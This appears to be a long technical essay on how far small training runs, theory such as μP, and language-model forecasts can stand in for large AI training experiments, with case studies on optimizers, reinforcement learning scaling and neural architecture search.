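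Small models trained at a low learning rate learn very little, but their results can still predict how datasets will rank for larger models. When each update is tiny, its effect depends mainly on whether the training data push the model in a direction that helps on the test data. The effect of a larger update also depends on the curvature of the loss, which can favor a different dataset. Across 23 datasets, the low learning rate raised the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and a tuned 1-billion-parameter model above 0.95, without requiring larger models or additional runs.

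### The shrinking advantage of new optimizers

In optimizer comparisons, a real reversal can be hard to tell from a badly run experiment. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. It found that tuning one setting of a commonly used AdamW baseline could double its training speed, the same gain claimed for several of the alternatives, including Muon. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. The paper's scaling law predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

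They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse near the end of a run, when the learning rate falls. A lab that stops runs early to save compute could therefore pick the worse one.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that the advantage shrinks as models grow. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model, then set the larger models' settings using μP, a rule for carrying settings from small to large models, and a rule for reducing weight decay in wider models. Muon stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead scaled Muon's settings in a way that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

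That is close to what Wen and colleagues measured, and their tuning may be part of the reason. For larger models, they adjusted AdamW's learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size, but they adjusted only the learning rate for Muon. They also ran a full search at 1.2 billion parameters to check their predicted settings, but only for AdamW. The two studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement.

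Very small errors in loss matter because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. By the same rule, a 1.4-fold advantage and a 1.1-fold advantage differ by only about 1.2% in loss. The use of Muon in Kimi K2 and other very large models makes it unlikely that the advantage disappears at 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

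### Abilities and failures that small models lack

Companies care about what a model can do, but benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that, after a transformation, scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Minor changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

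A lab can partly avoid this problem by comparing losses instead. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. Loss is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing an optimizer or a network design, but a poorer one for choosing data, since models trained on different datasets can have the same loss but different abilities.

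Some problems, such as training runs that suddenly become unstable, also appear in large models but not in small ones trained with the same settings. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reports that small models show two of the known instabilities if researchers raise the learning rate enough. Fixes that had worked in large models worked in the small ones too. In two other cases, the researchers could predict an instability before it appeared by tracking how the network's internal values and updates changed with model size.

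### Algorithmic progress that depends on scale

If important ideas help only large models, a lab that experiments at small scale could miss them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by removing the improvements from small models. The innovations they tested explained a factor of 7.9. Including other studies' estimates for data, tokenizers and a design that activates only part of the network raised the total to about 76.

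They attribute most of the difference to two changes becoming more valuable with scale. One is Chinchilla's rule. The other is the switch from LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time, to Transformers, which nearly all language models now use. In their experiments, Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute, the factor is 352. On a log scale, the two changes account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct. That total is a factor of 3,360, well short of 22,000.

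The older study looked for changes in the slopes of scaling laws and found them negligible. It relied on published results from models that differed in many ways, so Gundlach and colleagues' controlled experiments are better evidence on this point. But their largest Transformers had only 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 comes from extending the curves by several orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs could shrink that factor. When they varied the gap between the slopes by 25%, the two changes still accounted for most of the total.

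*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the evidence as conclusive and describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available training compute. In that case, even a sudden improvement in algorithms from automated research would not help until more chips were available.

A less extreme version allows more progress on fixed compute. In the example with methods A and B, a lab with a fixed training budget of 10,000 units gets the whole 2.6-fold gain as soon as it adopts B. It misses only the increase in B's advantage that would come with a larger budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly suggests that the gain in capabilities at a fixed budget may be larger when the budget is larger. A leading company with a fixed stock of chips could therefore get much more from a new algorithm than a small lab could.

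The history also doesn't show that researchers need frontier-scale runs to find such ideas. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper curve with very small models, and the Transformer was already ahead at that size. They are right that an idea that starts out worse would be harder to find. A lab would have to keep funding B through four losing runs because its slope looked promising, and might reasonably give up if the results were noisy.

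### Less reliable forecasts for reinforcement learning

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (P − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^k)

R is the success rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, P is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k sets how steep the curve is.

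Suppose two training recipes start at 0.20 and have a k of 1.5. One has a ceiling of 0.52 and an M of 2,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 0.61 and an M of 5,000 GPU-hours. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the recipe with the lower ceiling leads by 0.36 to 0.28. The recipe with the higher ceiling overtakes it at about 9,000 GPU-hours and leads by 0.60 to 0.52 at 50,000.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. When C is much smaller than M, the gain is approximately (P − R₀) × (C ÷ M)^k, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks the same as a low ceiling with an early one. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports this problem, since most of its runs ended before the curve leveled off. As a partial substitute for estimating the ceiling, it found that a model's loss before reinforcement learning strongly predicted its success rate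 after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes and found that some that lagged early did better later. Larger batches and longer answers, for example, slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. For stable recipes, curves fitted to early results predicted later ones well. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 100,000. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so smaller differences between recipes may be noise.

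Doubling the length of a run is a modest extrapolation compared with those made for ordinary training. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) successfully extrapolated further, predicting runs with up to 100 times the compute in two game environments. The predictions were much better with Elo scores, which rate players by who beats whom, than with average game scores. In one of the games, however, the best model size didn't rise steadily with compute, which a simple scaling law would miss.

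### What a lab can decide with small runs

Small runs can usually rule out clearly worse datasets, and with careful tuning they can compare optimizers and network designs. They can also expose some instabilities before a large run begins. They are much less reliable for choosing between nearly equal options, forecasting abilities that small models don't have, or finding the best performance a reinforcement learning recipe can reach. A lab still needs some large runs for those purposes.

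In Whitfill and Wu's formula, x is how much smaller an experiment can be than the run it predicts. The studies here support values from about 2 for reinforcement learning on language models to 10,000 for some decisions about data. But even the largest models in *DataDecide* took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations to train, less than a hundredth of the Moonlight run. Nobody has published a similar test with frontier models as the target.

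Part of the range in x clearly comes from skill. Counting compute correctly, lowering the learning rate for data comparisons and scaling Muon's weight decay all changed the conclusion without larger experiments. Trying 256 combinations of settings or running reinforcement learning for longer takes more compute, although a good experimenter will know when that is worthwhile. No study has given several researchers the same budget for small runs and compared their predictions, so nobody has measured a compute multiplier for this skill.

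Once someone publishes a correction, any lab can use it, so knowing it gives a better researcher little advantage. Skill should matter more for a new method, when nobody yet knows which settings have to change with size. Muon was such a method in 2025, and experienced research teams reached opposite conclusions about whether its advantage would last.

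## Whether theory and prediction can replace runs

If a lab can calculate the right settings for a large model, it doesn't have to search for them with training runs. The best example is μP (maximal update parametrization), the rule that Qiu and colleagues used to transfer settings from small models to large ones.

### Calculating the learning rate

*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu et al., 2022) starts from how the size of an update's effect depends on a network's width. Each unit multiplies its n inputs by weights and adds up the results. If the weights are random, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum is only about √n times the size of one term. Standard practice therefore gives the initial weights a size of about 1/√n, so the sum starts near 1 at any width.

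Updates, by contrast, push the weights in directions related to the inputs, so their effects add up instead of canceling. With an optimizer such as AdamW, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, and the sum changes by about η × n. If η is 0.001, the change is 0.26 at a width of 256 but 4.1 at a width of 4,096, which would be much larger than the original value. Dividing η by 16 when the network is 16 times as wide brings the change back to 0.26.

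Lowering the learning rate in every layer would also keep the first layer from learning much, because its number of inputs doesn't grow with the network's width. μP therefore has a separate rule for each type of layer.

| Layer | Size of initial weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | constant |
| Hidden | proportional to 1/√n | proportional to 1/n |
| Output | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |

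In a small image classifier with the usual parametrization, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the learning rate that worked best at a width of 128 also worked best at 8,192. A lab can therefore tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one.

To choose settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, Yang, Hu and colleagues tried 256 combinations on a model with 13 million parameters. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and BERT-large reached a lower loss with the chosen settings than with well-tuned published ones. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, they tuned a model 168 times smaller, using 7% of the compute of the final training run. The resulting model's performance was comparable to that of the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. However,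 the new model also used a different attention method and higher numerical precision, so μP may not account for all of the improvement.

A comparison on a translation task is cleaner because both approaches had the same compute, enough for either 5 tries on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. The median results were close, but the bottom quarter of direct searches did much worse than that of μP searches. Copying the small model's settings without μP made training fail.

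In this case, Yang and Hu had worked out how infinitely wide networks learn before the experiments began. But their theory doesn't explain why the method is so useful. The method relies on a small model that is wide enough to have the same best learning rate as the large model, even though its loss is still much worse. *Tensor Programs V* leaves this as an open question.

### Later corrections to μP

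The mathematical argument covered width. Yang, Hu and colleagues had only experimental support for copying settings to deeper networks, larger batches or longer training, and later work found that each of these needs its own rule.

*Don't be lazy* (2025) found that the best settings still shift with depth under μP. Its correction, CompleteP, scales down each layer's contribution in proportion to the number of layers, and this kept the best settings stable from 2 to 128 layers. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) added rules for batch size and training length. For example, quadrupling the training data at the same batch size means halving the learning rate. The rules let the team copy settings to a run with about 600 times the compute.

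They also tuned each type of layer separately on the small model, which would take far too many runs on a large one. With the best shared settings, the small model needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separately tuned version. The separately tuned settings still sped up training when carried over to the large model, but only by a factor of 1.32.

μP assumes that updates have more effect in wider networks. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found that, in language models, it held only briefly at the start of training. After that, an update that changed the weights by 1% had about the same effect at every width, so wide models no longer needed smaller updates.

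μP still works well when researchers combine it with a particular form of weight decay. Later in training, the relative size of AdamW's updates settles at a level proportional to √(η × λ), where λ is the strength of weight decay. μP lowers η in wide models, and this form of weight decay raises λ by the same factor, which cancels the effect. What remains is mostly a lower learning rate early in training. Kosson and colleagues could get most of the same benefit from a stronger warmup. The rule saves many runs, then, but partly for a different reason than the one in its derivation, and it took experiments to find that out.

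### Other calculations that guided or replaced trials

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) calls results like μP "local theories" because they help with one part of training without explaining the whole model. Several other local theories have made some experiments unnecessary.

Researchers already knew that deep networks were hard to train when work on initialization theory in the 2010s showed one reason. If each layer halves the average squared signal, 30 layers reduce it to about a billionth. A lab can avoid this by setting the size of the initial weights so that each layer preserves the signal, and it can calculate that size instead of finding it by trial and error.

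Engineers also knew from experience that larger batches eventually stop helping before they had a theory to predict when. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed measuring the gradient noise scale, which compares how much the gradient (the direction of the update) varies between training examples with the size of the average gradient. This gives a rough estimate of the critical batch size, B꜀. In their model, a batch of size B needs 1 + B꜀/B times the minimum number of steps and 1 + B/B꜀ times the minimum amount of data. At a quarter of the critical size, a run takes five times the minimum number of steps but only 1.25 times the minimum data. At four times the critical size, the two figures swap. A lab short of compute should therefore use smaller batches than one short of time. It still has to measure the noise during training, but one run can replace a search over many batch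 sizes.

Muon's theory and experiments developed together. One way to derive its update is to ask which change to a layer's weights lowers the loss fastest without changing the layer's output by more than a set amount for any input of a given size. The answer is an update with equal strength in every direction, which Muon approximates. Simon and colleagues list Muon among the theoretically motivated optimizers. But the derivation couldn't show whether faster learning would make up for the extra computation, which the speedrun contest tested.

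FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, needed the least experimental support. In attention, a model compares every token with every other token. For 4,096 tokens, each attention head (one of several that work in parallel) fills a table of 16.8 million numbers, though its inputs and outputs typically total only about a million. Moving the table to and from the chip's main memory can take longer than the calculation. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in faster memory and never stores the whole table. Researchers could predict that this would be faster by counting memory traffic. The output is the same apart from rounding, so they needed speed tests but no training runs to compare model quality.

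### Methods that worked before anyone understood them

Many other methods came from trial and error, and some of the first explanations for them were wrong. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales a layer's values using their average and spread within each batch. It made image networks train much faster. Ioffe and Szegedy thought it worked by keeping each layer's inputs steady while earlier layers changed. In 2018, after researchers had been using the method successfully for three years, Santurkar and colleagues added noise after normalization to make the inputs unsteady, and the networks still trained well. They argued that the method helps by making the loss change more smoothly as the weights change.

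Theory can also lead researchers to avoid methods that work. In a standard simplified analysis, gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature of the loss exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that the curvature in real networks often rises to about this limit and stays there while the loss keeps falling, at least when every update uses the whole dataset. Theorists later explained much of this behavior, as Simon and colleagues recount. A lab that treated the limit as strict would have ruled out useful learning rates.

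Simon and colleagues still expect a predictive theory of deep learning. They argue that researchers can measure every weight and update in a network, and that some overall quantities, such as the loss, follow simple laws. They answer the objection that decades of work have produced no such theory by saying that the field now has many more researchers and much better evidence. They hope their main open questions will be solved within ten years. They concede that theory plays little role in day-to-day practice and that nobody can yet reliably calculate scaling-law exponents in advance. A theory that did so could replace many of the small runs that labs use to fit scaling laws.

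AI systems that are better at mathematics might speed this up, but they would still need experiments to check their assumptions. The argument for μP followed from its assumptions, but one of them stopped being true early in training. Researchers had to measure real networks to discover this, though they could use small runs or runs a lab was doing anyway.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

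A researcher can also predict a result from experience, without a theory. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this kind of prediction on 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers. The two ideas in each pair had the same goal, such as making a model more accurate, and the task was to predict which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

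They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The system was right 77% of the time, but did no better than chance without the extra training. On 45 pairs about language models, the trained system got 64.4% right, while a majority vote of five experts, who each spent about nine minutes on a pair, got 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, so it isn't strong evidence that the system beats experts. Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic afterward raised the human score to 60%.

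The main risk in such a test is that the model already has access to the answers. To limit this, at least one idea in every test pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the search tool returned only papers from before that date, and the descriptions of the ideas left out results. The system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had, and adding a famous lab's name to the losing idea didn't mislead it. The researchers also checked 289 other features that might reveal the winner, such as how specialized an idea was. Accuracy averaged 81% when a feature pointed to the right answer and 69% when it pointed to the wrong one, so such clues may have helped somewhat but can't explain most of the result.

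Unpublished ideas are a better test for leakage. The system got 21 of 33 such comparisons right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The drop from 77% also suggests that predictions are less accurate for ideas that haven't gone through conference selection.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar score of 77.1% for a model with only 8 billion parameters, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Its main test is weaker evidence about future research, because the test ideas come from the same years as the training examples. Both results suggest that past papers contain useful information about what works, and that general models don't make full use of it without training on outcomes.

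### How many runs a forecast saves

A lab doesn't need to run an experiment whose result it already knows. Suppose it has plenty of ideas and runs only those a forecaster expects to work. The table shows how many times more good ideas it finds per run than if it chose at random, assuming the forecaster is equally accurate on good and bad ideas.

| Accuracy of forecasts | 20% of ideas are good | 5% of ideas are good |
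|---|---|---|
| 64% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 82% | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 4.1 | 10 |

Even a weak forecaster is useful, because querying it takes far less compute than most training runs. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test, found that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would raise or lower a score for 82% of 269 ideas on eight small machine learning tasks. Half of the prompts used to generate the ideas asked for changes that would make the score worse, so it may be harder to tell which of a lab's own ideas would help.

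Picking the best of many ideas is harder than comparing two. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model chose the better of two programs about 61% of the time but picked the best from a longer list only 31% of the time. An agent that used these predictions to decide what to run still reached good solutions six times as fast.

Agents may also be poor judges of their own ideas. In *rTaste*, agents proposed five small experiments at a time and ranked them before seeing any results. The experiment an agent ranked highest was the reviewers' favorite more often than chance would predict, but the study found no evidence that it was a better choice than the one the agent had written first.

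Forecasts can also work alongside small runs. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a model to choose which candidates an agent should run. This raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, and letting the model run small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. Forecasts alone therefore gave 60% of the total gain.

### Surprising results

The results that are hardest to predict are often the most valuable, because other researchers have probably not tried the ideas behind them. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a penalty on large weights, intending to make a dog-breed classifier worse. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop in the score, but the score rose by almost as much as it was predicted to fall. Each idea had only one run, so chance may have played a part, but a lab that trusted the forecast would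 not have tried the idea.

All five models in that study underestimated the size of large effects. For a real improvement of 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. Bansal and colleagues describe this as systematic underestimation, but any sensible forecaster with incomplete information would show the same pattern, because its best guess lies closer to the average result. Opus 5.5 explained 49% of the variation in results, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster with that much information would have predicted only about 1 for the same improvement. Even a well-calibrated model would therefore tend to underestimate the large effects that a lab most wants to find.

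This reduces the savings in the table. Suppose 20 of 100 ideas are good, and 4 of those 20 are surprising and each worth five times as much as an ordinary good idea. A forecaster recognizes 95% of the ordinary good ideas but only 30% of the surprising ones. The forecaster still recognizes 82% of the good ideas overall, but the lab's gain per run falls from 2.7 times to 1.9 times, and the lab misses most of its best discoveries.

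A lab can limit this loss by running the experiments it is least sure about. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict a program's output along with its confidence, and ran the program only when confidence was low. This improved an agent's average results by up to 22% while using less computing time for real runs. The method doesn't help when the model is confident but wrong, so a lab would also need to run a random sample of rejected ideas to check the model's predictions.

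### Simulating an experiment by thought

In principle, a researcher who knew the code, the data and the random seed could predict even surprising results by working through every calculation in a training run. Davidson, who raised this extreme case, accepts that it isn't feasible.

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters needs ten tokens to work out one multiplication in writing. Each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so the model uses 2 trillion operations to reproduce a single operation. A Modded NanoGPT speedrun attempt, which takes 0.4 H100 hours, involves roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Working through it in writing would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 10 million times the compute of the Moonlight training run. The model could write a program to do the arithmetic instead, but running that program would mean running the experiment.

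Thinking saves compute only when it finds a shortcut around the full calculation. μP provides one for the learning rate, and FlashAttention's count of memory accesses provided another. Both concern a single quantity that depends on few details of the data. Whether a new method will make a model better at reasoning depends on much more, and nobody has shown that every such question has a shortcut. Seed noise also limits how accurate predictions can be, and in Jaffe and Sherburn's prediction test the best models got only about halfway from a naive guess to that limit.

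## What neural architecture search showed about automated experiments

Researchers have already automated one kind of machine learning experiment on a large scale. In neural architecture search (NAS), a program proposes designs for neural networks, scores them, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. Between 2016 and 2018, the compute needed for one search fell more than 10,000-fold. Other researchers then tested how much of the credit belonged to the programs rather than to the people who had set them up.

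*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides a NAS system into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program may try, the search strategy picks the next design to try, and the performance estimation strategy predicts how good a design is. In early systems, people built all three parts in advance and the program only filled in the details.

### How the compute per search fell

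Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small network called the controller to write descriptions of image classifiers. Each classifier trained for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and its accuracy on held-out images served as the controller's reward. The system trained 12,800 designs, using 800 GPUs at once. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than a similar human design's.

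That search took 28 days, according to *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017). That makes 22,400 GPU-days, or about 42 GPU-hours per design. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), gives two weeks, which would halve both GPU figures.

The 2017 system, NASNet, needed 2,000 GPU-days. It ran on faster chips, but its problem was also easier. The program designed only two small building blocks, called cells, and people decided how to stack them into a network. The search used small networks on CIFAR-10, and the team then built a much larger network from the best cells. That network matched the best known accuracy on ImageNet, a far bigger dataset.

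In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) searched the same space by evolution. Their program kept a pool of 100 designs. At each step it copied a good design with a small random change, trained the copy and discarded the oldest design in the pool. In a controlled comparison, evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search. Evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, but the two ended with similar accuracy.

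These systems trained every candidate separately. Two methods from 2018 avoided that, and the compute per search fell from thousands of GPU-days to a few.

| System | Search compute (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 22,400 | 3.65% |
| NASNet, 2017 | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| Evolution (AmoebaNet), 2018 | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS, 2018 | less than 0.7 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, 2018 | 4 | 2.76% |

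The systems ran on different chips, so the compute figures are only roughly comparable. The error rates aren't fully comparable either, because every system after the first trained its final network with cutout, which hides part of each training image. Cutout alone lowered the error rate of a small NASNet model from 3.41% to 2.65%.

### Scoring designs without training each one

*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which treats the whole search space as one large network. Each candidate design uses some of the network's connections, and all candidates share the same weights. Training one candidate partly trains the others, so the search program can score a new candidate on a batch of images without training it first. The program then trains only the winner from scratch. The search took under 16 hours on one GPU.

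Because the shared weights are a compromise between many designs, scores based on them can be misleading. A design may do badly with the shared weights even if it would do very well with its own.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, replaced the choice between designs with a mixture. Each connection in the network applies all the candidate operations at once and adds up their outputs:

output = w₁ × o₁(x) + w₂ × o₂(x) + …

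Here x is the input, o₁ and o₂ are operations such as a convolution or an average, and the mixing weights w are positive and add up to 1. Because the mixing weights vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust them like any other parameter. DARTS alternates between improving the network's ordinary weights on training data and improving the mixing weights on validation data. When the search ends, it keeps the operations with the largest mixing weights and drops the rest.

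This saves compute but relies on two approximations. First, DARTS estimates the effect of changing a mixing weight from a single training step, while an exact measurement would require retraining the network to the end. Second, the mixture is a different network from the final design. If the weights on a connection end at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and DARTS keeps only the first operation, it discards 60% of the mixture that the other layers were trained with.

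### Random search as a control

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, pointed out that published methods had hardly been tested against a serious random baseline. The ENAS paper used a single random design for comparison, and the DARTS paper used 8 or 24. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and let it use the same kinds of shortcut.

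One version used a method related to Hyperband to stop weak designs early. It tried more than 300 designs on Penn Treebank, a language-modeling dataset, and more than 700 on CIFAR-10. The other version used weight sharing but picked designs at random. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
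| Earlier random baseline | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| ENAS, retrained | 58.6 | 2.91% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |

Random search with weight sharing did about as well as DARTS. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search on Penn Treebank with different seeds, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, so the results don't show which method is better. Liu and colleagues, who introduced DARTS, had attributed its compute savings to gradient descent. If random search does nearly as well with weight sharing, most of those savings must have come from weight sharing.

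Faster scoring let a program consider hundreds or thousands of times as many designs, while choosing among them more cleverly added very little. Fully training one design took 720 minutes on Penn Treebank and 240 on CIFAR-10. Early stopping reduced the average to 9 and 19 minutes, and weight sharing reduced it to roughly 0.2 and 0.8 minutes.

A human-designed network still had the best Penn Treebank perplexity in the comparison, at 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent NAS papers at leading conferences provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

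### How weight sharing scrambled the rankings

In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared three search methods (ENAS, DARTS and NAO) with choosing designs at random. They ran each method ten times and trained the chosen designs in the same way as ten random ones. On CIFAR-10, the three methods averaged 96.6 to 96.9% accuracy and the random designs averaged 96.5%. On Penn Treebank, only ENAS did better than random, by 0.25 points of perplexity.

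To find out why, they tested the methods on a benchmark of 423,624 designs whose accuracy was already recorded. The best design from ten runs had a 7% chance of beating ten random picks for ENAS, 24% for DARTS and 62% for NAO. When ENAS and NAO learned from the recorded accuracies instead of scores from shared weights, their chances rose to 90% and 92%. So the search strategies worked, but weight sharing had given them inaccurate scores. The ranking from shared weights had a correlation of only 0.195 with the true one, which means it put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

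A rough calculation shows how much this matters for a fixed budget. Suppose a lab spends 40 GPU-hours with each scoring method in turn, at Li and Talwalkar's CIFAR-10 speeds, and picks the design with the highest score. Scores and true quality are both assumed to follow bell curves. The correlation between them is taken from Yu's ranking for weight sharing and is assumed for early stopping. The example ignores seed noise.

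| Scoring method | Designs scored | Correlation with true quality | Expected quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 standard deviations above average |
| Early stopping | 126 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Weight sharing | 3,000 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Weight sharing evaluates 300 times as many designs as full training but chooses a worse one. Early stopping makes the best choice of the three if its correlation with true quality is above about 0.6. A lab could do better by using shared weights to pick a shortlist and then fully training the shortlisted designs, but a ranking this poor would leave out many of the best designs.

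Later evidence was also mixed. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found that weight sharing could improve on random search, but inconsistently. In one case, it had only a 61% chance of beating random search given the same amount of time.

### Search spaces and training tricks chosen by people

Random designs did well in these tests partly because people had filled the search spaces with good options. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, measured this by comparing each of eight search methods with the average random design from its search space, on five image datasets. The search method did worse than the random average in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and the largest improvement on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points.

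The study then held the designs fixed and changed how the networks were trained. Replacing plain training with a full set of tricks, including cutout, longer training and wider layers, raised accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. Random designs trained with all the tricks reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result.

Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. Their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%, so finding the best of them would have gained only 0.53 points over an average random pick. The average error of 2.97% is close to what ENAS and DARTS achieved and well below Zoph and Le's 3.65%, although better training accounts for part of that difference. When Yang and colleagues replaced the available operations with deliberately poor ones, average accuracy fell by just 0.18 points, so most of the quality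 probably came from the human-designed cell structure.

Seed noise is a serious problem in such a narrow space. Retraining 32 of the designs with a different seed changed accuracy by 0.13 points on average and reversed the order of about a quarter of all pairs.

Search can still be useful. Zoph and colleagues found that reinforcement learning beat random search by more than a percentage point when each candidate had its own training run. Search works only when the candidates differ by more than the noise and the scores are accurate enough to tell them apart.

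### The better record of automated tuning

Programs that tune settings such as the learning rate often have both. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) showed that random trials find models as good as those from a regular grid, or better, in a small fraction of the computing time, because most settings hardly matter. Suppose a lab tunes five settings and only one of them affects the result. A grid with three values per setting takes 243 runs but tests only three values of the setting that matters, while 243 random trials test 243 values of it.

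*Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra et al., 2011) found random search unreliable for tuning a difficult type of network, while methods that learned from earlier trials beat the best published results. The paper also observes that people tune efficiently when they can run only a few trials, but that algorithms find better results when many are possible.

A public contest in 2020 tested this on a larger scale. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes how competing programs tuned standard models on real datasets. Contestants couldn't see the final problems, and nobody could intervene while the programs ran. As the title states, Bayesian optimization beat random search. According to *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), entries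 that combined several optimizers or drew on experience from other problems tended to do best. So choosing experiments well saves compute, even when a fairly simple program chooses them.

### Primer and Lion

Some automated searches have also produced lasting discoveries. In 2021, So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search to modify the program that defines a Transformer. The main changes in the resulting model, Primer, were simple. It added a convolution to the attention layers and squared the output of a standard function called ReLU. The team reported that Primer cut training compute to about a quarter in one comparison with a 500-million-parameter model. The squared ReLU was later adopted in the Modded NanoGPT speedrun and by Nvidia for its Nemotron-4 models. This shows that the component is useful, but it doesn't confirm the fourfold saving.

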